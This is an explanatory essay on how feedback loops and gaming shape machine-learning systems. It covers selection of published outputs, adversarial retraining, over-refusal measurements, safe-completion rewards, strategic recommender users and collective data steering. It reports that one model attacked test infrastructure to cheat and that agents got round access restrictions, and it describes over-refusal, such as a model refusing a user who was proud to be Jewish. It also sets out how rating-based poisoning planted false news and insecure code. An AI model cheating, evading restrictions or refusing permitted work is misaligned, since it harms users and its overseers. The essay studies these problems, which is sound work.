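Developers can train on user behaviour without building a reward. They collect text from the web, and some of it is earlier models' output that people chose to publish. For example, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues note in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) that GPT-3.5's training data included text people had produced with GPT-3. People are more likely to share a travel plan or a piece of code if it works. Corrêa and colleagues prove that training on text selected in this way is a form of reinforcement learning with an implicit reward.

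Suppose a model produces $N$ outputs, and let $R_i$ be 1 if people keep output $i$ and 0 if they discard it. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, would change the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives output $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that raises its logarithm fastest. Discarded outputs drop out of the sum because their reward is 0, so the update pushes the model only towards the $N_+$ outputs that people kept. Ordinary fine-tuning on the kept outputs gives the same sum, divided by $N_+$ instead of $N$. The two methods therefore move the model in the same direction and differ only in step size.

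Real collections also contain output from older models. If these supply a share $\lambda$ of the kept data, the effective reward for a kept output is proportional to

$$(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

Outputs that the older models produced more readily than the current one does therefore receive extra weight.

Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle. A program that checks plans stood in for the users. After each round the researchers discarded invalid plans, kept the shortest valid plan for each task, and trained the next generation on everything kept so far.

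| Tasks solved out of 1,000 (average of three runs) | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 52 | 110 | 154 |
| Rovers (planning for robots on Mars) | 41 | 131 | 206 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) | 33 | 58 | 97 |

Selection accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the fifth generation solved only 79 Blocksworld tasks, despite training on 4,017 outputs instead of 356. Later generations also found longer plans, of up to 35 steps in Blocksworld, where the original model had mostly stopped at 20. The test tasks also supplied the training plans, so memorised solutions could explain some of the gain. Memorisation can't have been very effective, though, since the fifth generation solved only 154 Blocksworld tasks after training on plans for 356.

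The implicit reward worked well here because the program judged every plan correctly. On the web, the reward depends instead on people's reasons for sharing. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward is opaque and hard to control, and that it could push a model in the opposite direction to its safety training. Biases in what people or tools select might also accumulate over generations. They didn't test these risks, and their experiments involved no users.

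A bias could build up quickly through what people choose to publish, even if nobody is trying to influence the model. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are striking but wrong, and the rest are correct but dull. People publish 5% of the striking answers and 1% of the dull ones. If the next model trained only on published answers and reproduced their proportions, 36% of its answers would be striking but wrong. The figure would rise to 74% in the following generation and 93% in the one after that. Real training sets also contain much other text, which would slow the process.

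The developer would also find this problem hard to diagnose. Cursor could fix how it treated broken tool calls because it had the examples it was discarding. A company that trains on published text sees only the outputs people kept, so it can't compare them with the rejected ones to work out what the selection rewarded.

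## Retraining on the failures that users expose

A developer who can see how people beat the system can collect those cases, label them correctly and train on them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual form of this, adversarial training, as a loop that alternates between searching for inputs that defeat the model and training on them. It adds that the method is not enough by itself. Users do much of the searching for the developer, but the cases they expose show only that the system failed, and the model has to infer what it should have detected.

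### What a patch can teach

Suppose a lender finds that 200 of its defaulted loans went to people with forged payslips. All the forgeries copied one payroll program's template and named a small firm as the employer. The lender adds the 200 cases to its training data, labelled "reject". The new model might learn any of three rules that fit all 200 cases: reject payslips that use that template (a surface feature), reject everyone who works for a small firm (a blunt rule), or reject forged payslips (the intended distinction).

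| Test case | Rejects the template | Rejects small firms | Rejects forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery, same template, small firm | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Forgery, new template, small firm | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Genuine payslip, same template, small firm | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Forgery, new template, large firm | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

If the lender tests the model only on more forgeries like the ones it collected, the patch will look completely successful no matter which rule the model learned. The rest of the training data can keep the model from learning a bad rule only if it contains enough genuine payslips that resemble the forged ones.

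### The spam filter and the spammer

Spam filters have had this problem for decades. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early filters worked well until spammers learned to disguise their messages, and how each repair led to new disguises. The paper models the contest as a game in which the spammer gains when spam gets through but is penalised for every change to a message, while the filter is penalised far more for blocking a genuine message than for missing spam.

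They tested the model on real messages from a linguistics mailing list, with a simulated spammer who knew the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message.

| Filter and mail | Spam missed, of 481 | Genuine mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, original mail | 94 | 2 |
| Standard filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the changes, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

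The filter that anticipated the changes recovered everything the standard one had lost. It also blocked fewer genuine messages, because a message that looks like unaltered spam is probably innocent if spammers alter nearly everything they send. But this filter was given the spammer's costs and strategy, and a filter in real use would have to guess them. It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, though the standard filter missed 408.

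Dalvi and colleagues then continued the game, fitting a new model to the altered mail after each round. The filter that anticipated changes beat the standard one every time, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Suppose the word "syntax" appears in 20% of genuine messages and 1% of spam, so a spam filter treats it as evidence that a message is genuine. Spammers then add it to every message. After retraining, the word is five times as common in spam as in genuine mail, so the filter counts it against genuine messages too. Spammers stop using it, the filter is retrained on newer messages and favors the word again, and spammers bring it back.

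Training on all past mail would end this cycle, as it did in the lending simulations. Spammers would keep adding the word whenever it helped them, until it had appeared in about 20% of all the spam on record and no longer helped the filter identify spam. The filter would stop making that mistake because it had lost a useful clue, and it would have learned nothing more about what makes a message spam.

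### Over-refusal and how to measure it

Developers of language models use a similar patch. They collect harmful requests that a model answered, pair them with refusals, and train the model on the pairs. A common side effect is over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon because it has learned to refuse questions about blowing up houses.

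Researchers measure over-refusal with matched prompts. XSTest, a 2023 test set, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, so a model can't do well on both by reacting to alarming words. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea to 580 prompts. It makes some of the unsafe prompts by removing or changing whatever made the safe version safe, and it marks the words most likely to trigger a refusal. It also adds a set of longer conversations.

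Both halves of such a test matter, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 models with publicly available weights. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a large set of borderline prompts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
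|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, so how often a model refuses harmless prompts barely predicts how safe it is. Airavata refused the most harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can be safe without over-refusing, at least on this test.

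The errors also affect some people more than others. Llama-3-8B refused to reply to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the stated grounds that a response might seem discriminatory. The related Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Mentioning a group seems to have become a reason to refuse, much like the payroll template in the lending example.

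### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn from refusal training by removing the harmful part of each training prompt. A request for help with stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They used a Llama 3 model modified to refuse very little. It refused about 4% of the harmless versions before refusal training, all of them after training on refusals alone, and still 71% when ordinary harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training.

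General examples of good behaviour therefore did little to correct the rule. Harmless examples built from the harmful prompts themselves worked much better:

| | Before refusal training | With about 22,000 general harmless examples | With 248 matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Borderline harmless requests refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
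| Harmful requests answered (one of three tests) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples almost eliminated absurd refusals of maths problems. They helped less with borderline requests and slightly weakened protection against harmful ones, so the model had learned only part of the intended distinction. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss evasive answers.

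The wording of the refusals used in training also affects how many safe requests a model answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on the same 256 harmful requests but varied the responses. When each response began with a stock apology followed by reasons, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest. It answered 71% when the responses gave only the reasons, and 80% when the reasons named the specific thing the user had asked for.

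A model can learn to produce a stock apology by reacting to alarming words, but it has to identify the harm to explain what is wrong with a particular request. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6% on both main safety tests. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with a somewhat larger loss of safety of up to 8%.

These experiments used small models and short training runs. Over-refusal can also appear early in training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of safety training.

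### Over-refusal in current systems

The leading companies have largely dealt with over-refusal in the models themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. Both companies tested their own models.

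Some companies still apply blunt rules through separate filters placed around a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers diverted queries on some topics to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the company tuned these safeguards conservatively and that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them on average. But that average included many sessions that never touched the restricted topics. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

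After researchers complained, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, updated its training data and consulted experts. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the revised classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless queries than the original. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, so the filter still sorts partly by topic, which is a deliberate choice. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and accepted that the filter would block some harmless work. Blocking an innocent user is evidence that a rule is imprecise, but doesn't prove that the system has drifted from what its developer wants.

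### Judging the answer instead of the request

In 2025 OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. In their example, o3, which was trained this way, received two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so the model had learned to judge requests by their wording.

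The newer method, safe completion, scores the answer. One grader rates its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting safer alternatives. Suppose that, for a risky request, a fully detailed answer has $h = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a general answer without the dangerous details has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. For a harmless request, the full answer gets a reward of 1, so training discourages needless refusals.

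OpenAI used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completion was safer on "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, and roughly as safe elsewhere, with a small decline on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Its safe answers were also more helpful. On malicious requests, where the model now offered alternatives, their helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

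The graders in this comparison applied the same OpenAI content policies that the training reward was based on. A separate test is more informative because its human reviewers didn't see the policies. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completion, also did better than o3, although the two models differ in many other ways. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

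The reward is still a proxy. If the safety grader mistakenly scored the detailed answer 0.7, that answer's reward would be 0.7 and training would favour it over the general answer. Safe completion checks something closer to the harm that OpenAI wants to prevent, which removes the incentive to judge a request by its wording, but a model can still learn what the graders overlook.

### When a few failures were enough

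Patches sometimes generalise well. *Rapid Response* (2024) studied defences that a company could update soon after noticing a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. The researchers fine-tuned a guard model, which screens requests, on a few observed examples and on similar ones generated automatically. Both the observed kinds of attack and unfamiliar ones then succeeded substantially less often, while refusals of harmless queries rose only modestly. The generated examples were important, probably because they varied the surface features while keeping the attack the same.

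Another approach trains the model to respond consistently whether or not a request is disguised. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) paired 100 harmful requests with disguised versions and trained a model to respond to both as it would to the plain request. The test used 100 different requests with disguises in the same format, so it measured generalization to new requests more than to new kinds of disguise.

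OpenAI has evidence of wider generalisation. Its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arise. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test that gave agents extremely hard security problems and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the test's infrastructure. It didn't create similar tasks for training. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another test, built after Astra's training had finished, agents met warnings or access restrictions during workplace tasks. Sol tried to get round them 64% of the time, and Astra 19%.

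These results don't isolate the effect of training on past failures, because the two models differ in other ways. OpenAI also cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. But the results are hard to explain if Astra had learned to avoid only the particular failures it was trained on.

### Tests that separate a learned goal from a learned check

A new model's higher score on its predecessor's failures is, by itself, weak evidence of improvement. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails on a random 10% of prompts. On the prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, even though the new model is no better overall. Some of OpenAI's tests could mislead in this way because they consist of attacks designed to beat earlier models or conversations that those models handled badly.

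Matched pairs are a better test if some change the harmful element while keeping the wording similar, and others change the wording while keeping the harm. The model's decision should change for the first kind but not for the second. XSTest uses pairs of the first kind, and the two pyrotechnics requests are a pair of the second kind. A model that relies on surface features will fail on one or both kinds.

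A developer also needs new kinds of failure, ideally from people or programs that had no part in the training. For its main jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model whose output it hadn't used in training. The value of outside attackers is clearer in its tests of prompt injection, where an attacker tries to redirect an agent through text it reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own automated attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. On a set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%. The tests differ in other ways, but the internal figure would have been a poor predictor of the external one.

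The same principle applies to factual errors. OpenAI retests its models on conversations in which users flagged a mistake, and records whether the model repeats that mistake and whether it makes any error at all. A model that had only memorised corrections would stop repeating the flagged mistakes but would still make others. Astra improved on both measures, although part of the drop in overall errors could come from avoiding the flagged mistakes.

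A system can get a perfect test score and still fail occasionally. One that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent trials. A fixed set of prompts also can't show how users will respond to the patch. In the spam game, every new filter worked against the most recent mail, and its weakness appeared only when the spammer responded. A developer has to keep testing after release, with attackers who can adapt to the new version and a sample of ordinary users whose harmless requests it might now refuse.

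## Users who give feedback in order to steer the next update

Users of a system that keeps learning can click or rate to influence its next version, as well as react to the current one as spammers do with a filter. A listener who wants more punk might give a thumbs-up to a punk song they dislike. This counts as gaming even if the listener is only trying to help the algorithm, because the thumbs-up no longer means that they liked the song.

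### Evidence from a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary people give feedback in order to steer an algorithm. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them over two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the public's taste in music. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences between the groups reflected what people believed about the algorithm.

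Participants who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked listening time. Expecting recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs and skip 3.0 more within five seconds.

Some participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time gave fewer ratings than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. If participants were acting strategically, though, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those whose own recommendations depended on it, and the experiment found no clear sign of this. The researchers suggest that most participants already assumed likes count for more than listening time.

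In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering the apps they normally use. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely. Some people avoided clicking on things they liked so that the algorithm wouldn't pigeonhole them. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

### Steering one's own recommendations

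Cen and colleagues define a strategic user as one who chooses behaviour to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t),$$

where $Z_t$ is the recommendation at step $t$, $B_t$ is what the user does with it, and $U$ is the user's payoff. A naive user considers only the current step.

Suppose playing a guilty-pleasure song is worth 3 to a listener. The listener believes that playing it will fill the next ten slots with similar songs worth 1 each, while skipping it will fill them with varied songs worth 2 each. Playing is worth $3 + 10 = 13$ in total and skipping is worth 20, so a strategic listener skips a song they would enjoy.

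A listener might skip a song they like because the platform would otherwise play too many similar ones, and the platform records a dislike. This does no harm while the algorithm stays the same, since the listener gets the variety they wanted. But if the next version repeated similar songs less, the same listener would play the song, while the old data would predict a skip. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove a general version of this. Steering can benefit a platform with a fixed algorithm by compensating for the algorithm's defects, but it can make the platform's forecast of a new algorithm's performance arbitrarily bad. They recommend designing algorithms that give users no reason to steer, for instance by letting them choose between several algorithms.

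Live tests can also mislead when users give feedback to steer the next update. If a new algorithm attracts more likes, people may prefer its recommendations, or they may be using likes more often to correct them.

Steering also takes effort and foresight. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide sensibly whether to open something but can't control how long they then spend on it. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for 10 minutes and more valuable ones for 4, and the algorithm maximises viewing time. Recommending the valuable videos produces more viewing time only if the user opens fewer than 40% of the tempting ones. Refusing tempting videos means giving up some enjoyment now, so it is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up with recommendations that serve the algorithm's objective. Shirali shows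 that adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look.

### Steering a model that other people use

The listeners in these examples want a better service for themselves. When everyone shares one model, feedback can also change the service for others, and some people may give it for that reason. A single person normally supplies too little data to affect the model, but a group can coordinate its feedback.

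Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, work out how large the group must be. Their setting reverses strategic classification, because here the users anticipate how the developer will train. If the group supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data, the developer trains on the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0,$$

where $P^*$ is the group's data and $P_0$ is everyone else's. Members add a signal to their data, such as an unusual formatting mark in a résumé, and attach the label they want the model to associate with it. The group's success $S$ is the chance that the model will then give this label to a random person who adds the signal. If the model is the best possible classifier for the mixture,

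$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal, and $\Delta$, which is at most 1, is the largest lead that any other label has over the group's label in such data. (In a 2024 revision, the researchers corrected how the guarantee weakens for imperfect classifiers.)

The group can be small because it has to outnumber only the people who carry the same signal with a different label. With $\Delta = 1$ and a signal that occurs naturally once in 10,000 cases, a group supplying 0.1% of the data is enough for a 90% success rate. If the signal occurs once in 100 cases, guaranteeing that rate requires about 9%.

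The researchers tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a language model that predicted ten kinds of IT skill. When the simulated group could change both the text and the labels, it controlled the predictions by changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to change about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. This put the target skill on the model's list of predictions but did not reliably make it the top prediction. Training the model for longer made it easier to steer.

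The simulation took the group's existence for granted, but real groups face free-riding. Suppose joining costs $c$, members gain $S$, and outsiders get a fraction $\gamma$ of that gain without joining. Joining is worthwhile only if

$$S > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, no one has a selfish reason to join until the group's success rate exceeds 50%, above which the group can sustain itself.

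Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success fell from nearly 100% to nearly 25% in some cases when a second group acted at the same time. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues derive guarantees that each group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

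### Changing a language model through ratings

A person who rates a chatbot has less control than a freelancer who writes a résumé, because the model writes the text being rated. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one hostile user could still change a model's answers to all users. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the model's answers. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary preference data and trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter open model, mostly with KTO, the method Williams and colleagues used. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

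| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in two-option questions | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall ability would have missed the attack.

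The open-ended column is closer to ordinary use, and the attack mostly failed to plant new facts there. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, the model gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely to do so. Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, a method that trains on pairs of answers. They call the effect comparable, but the reported rates were only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended answers.

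Adding honest data barely weakened the attack. With 100 hostile examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The formula for collective action may explain this, although it covers classifiers, not language models. The fraction $(1-\alpha)\xi/\alpha$ is the number of honest examples carrying the signal divided by the number of examples from the group. Collecting more honest ratings on other subjects doesn't change this ratio.

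Hillel and colleagues trained small models on all of the attacker's ratings. They couldn't test safeguards that companies may use, such as limiting how much any one account contributes or filtering ratings before training.

### BlenderBot 3 and hostile users

Meta made an early attempt at this kind of filtering with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to the American public in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report that about 30% of users held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. To see whose feedback they could trust, they asked paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the chatbot's messages.

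| User's feedback on the message | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Marked inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

A thumbs-up was a slightly weaker sign of quality in adversarial conversations, where the share of good messages was 4 percentage points higher with a thumbs-up, compared with 7 points in other conversations. Complaints were about as informative in both groups. Rude users therefore weren't much less honest in their ratings. Someone who wants to steer the model can also be polite, so a filter for toxic language would probably miss the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study.

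Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements from paid crowdworkers as well as feedback from the public, and looked for ways to filter out noisy or hostile feedback. They kept adversarial conversations to teach the chatbot to behave well when provoked. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new version's responses good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Because the training also used crowdworkers' judgements, the improvement doesn't show how much the public's ratings contributed.

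Later work looks for unreliable raters more directly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known differences in quality between models to filter and weight preference data from unvetted users. This should catch careless raters, but a strategic rater could answer honestly on most subjects and lie only about the one they care about. Unusual rating patterns are also weak evidence of manipulation, as *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varies significantly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation.

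### Making honest rating the best strategy

A developer can combine ratings in a way that gives raters no reason to lie, instead of trying to detect dishonest ratings. A rule for combining ratings is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Suppose three people say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. Their ideals are 3, 4 and 8.

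| Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 8 (all honest) | 5.0 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 10 (third person exaggerates) | 5.7 | 4 |
| 0, 4, 10 (first person exaggerates too) | 4.7 | 4 |

Under the average, the third person gains by exaggerating, which gives the first a reason to exaggerate too. Neither can gain under the median. For example, the third person can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which moves it further from 8.

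In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) adapt a classical description of all strategyproof rules to AI training. Such a rule in effect gives each person a menu of results that depends only on what the others report, then picks that person's favourite. In the example, the other two reports limit the third person's menu to results from 3 to 4, and an honest report already gets them 4.

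Ordinary training on human preferences has no such protection. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this training can implicitly combine ratings like a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which answers have two features, which could stand for detail and warmth. One rater values only detail and the other only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the developer picks A. If the first rater claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent value drops to 0.5 and the developer picks B. The first rater's benefit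 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ raters can achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one voter or choose between two options fixed in advance.

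Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. Following any one rater, even one picked at random, gives an average benefit of 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the compromise. A rule that chooses between two fixed options does no better if both are worthless.

To avoid this result, the researchers assume that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Each feature then resembles the caution scale, and a median can work. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

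1. Estimate separately how much each rater values each feature.
2. Work out a margin of error for each estimate.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature, allowing for those margins.
4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable values that remain.

Estimation errors can shift the median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. Let $d$ be the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons each rater makes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rater can gain at most

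$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

by lying, where $\kappa$ is larger if the comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. If raters are honest, average benefit falls short of the optimum by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as raters join. The second grows with the number of raters unless each one also supplies much more data. If 10 raters make 1,000 comparisons each, 100 raters would have to make 100,000 each to keep the second term the same. Public chatbots are in the opposite position, with millions of users who each rate very little.

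Wojtowicz and colleagues set the estimation problem aside and ask which rules would work if raters reported their full preferences. They prove that two rules are strategyproof. One lets raters vote separately on each choice the model will face, and the other follows a rater picked at random. Voting ignores how strongly raters feel, so six with a slight preference can outvote four whom the result would seriously harm.

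### Who the raters are and what they want

These guarantees depend on assumptions that public feedback often violates. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population the model should serve, and that the developer decides which answers each rater compares. But a chatbot's users choose their own prompts, as the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiment did. The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful, because tuning models for warmth made them less accurate.

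The theory also assumes that each person has only one account, because every report counts toward the median. In the caution example, the third person could open two more accounts and report 8 from all three. The reports would then be 3, 4, 8, 8 and 8, and the median would be 8, as that person wanted.

Raters may also care about something other than the model's behaviour. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers paid workers who want money or influence over the long run. Its method gives more weight to workers whose past feedback proved accurate, which makes honesty their best strategy. Over $T$ rounds, the method's total loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The method requires a way to tell which feedback was accurate, and there may not be one for questions of taste or politics.

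Even a strategyproof rule only gives users a reason to report their preferences honestly, and those preferences may differ from what the developer intends. If a user wants a chatbot to spread false financial news and says so, the rule will count that preference like any other. It will also count the sincere approval of users who enjoy flattery.

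## Decision rules that make gaming pay less

A strategyproof rule gives raters no reason to misreport what they want, but a borrower who won't repay still wants the loan and so has a reason to game the lender's rule. For decisions like lending, a developer can plan for gaming before releasing a rule by choosing which data it uses, how much weight each item gets and how much to tell people about it. These choices require information that ordinary training data often lacks, and they can burden honest users as well as the developer.

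### Weighting data by how hard it is to fake

Frankel and Kartik's model, in which a developer should put less weight on data that people can manipulate, has only one feature. A lender with hundreds of features also needs to know which ones are easiest to change. Björkegren and colleagues build this into the training itself. They assume that raising feature $k$ by $a$ units costs a person $\tfrac{1}{2}c_k a^2$. If the rule pays $\beta_k$ per unit, the person adds $\beta_k/c_k$ units, for the same reason as in Frankel and Kartik's model. The developer then chooses the weights that minimise

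$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\,(x_k + \beta_k/c_k)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x_k$ is the person's honest behaviour, $y$ is the right decision and $\alpha$ is a constant. A standard regression leaves out $\beta_k/c_k$, so it assumes that behaviour will stay the same whatever the rule rewards. In the full method the costs also vary between people.

A simpler option is to drop every feature that looks easy to fake. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that this reduces gaming but also removes useful information, and sometimes makes predictions worse. In their data, a phone's average battery level was among the most predictive features and easy to manipulate.

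### The field experiment in Kenya

To find out how much effort faking takes, Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of their phone use, much as digital lenders in Kenya do. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid small weekly rewards instead.

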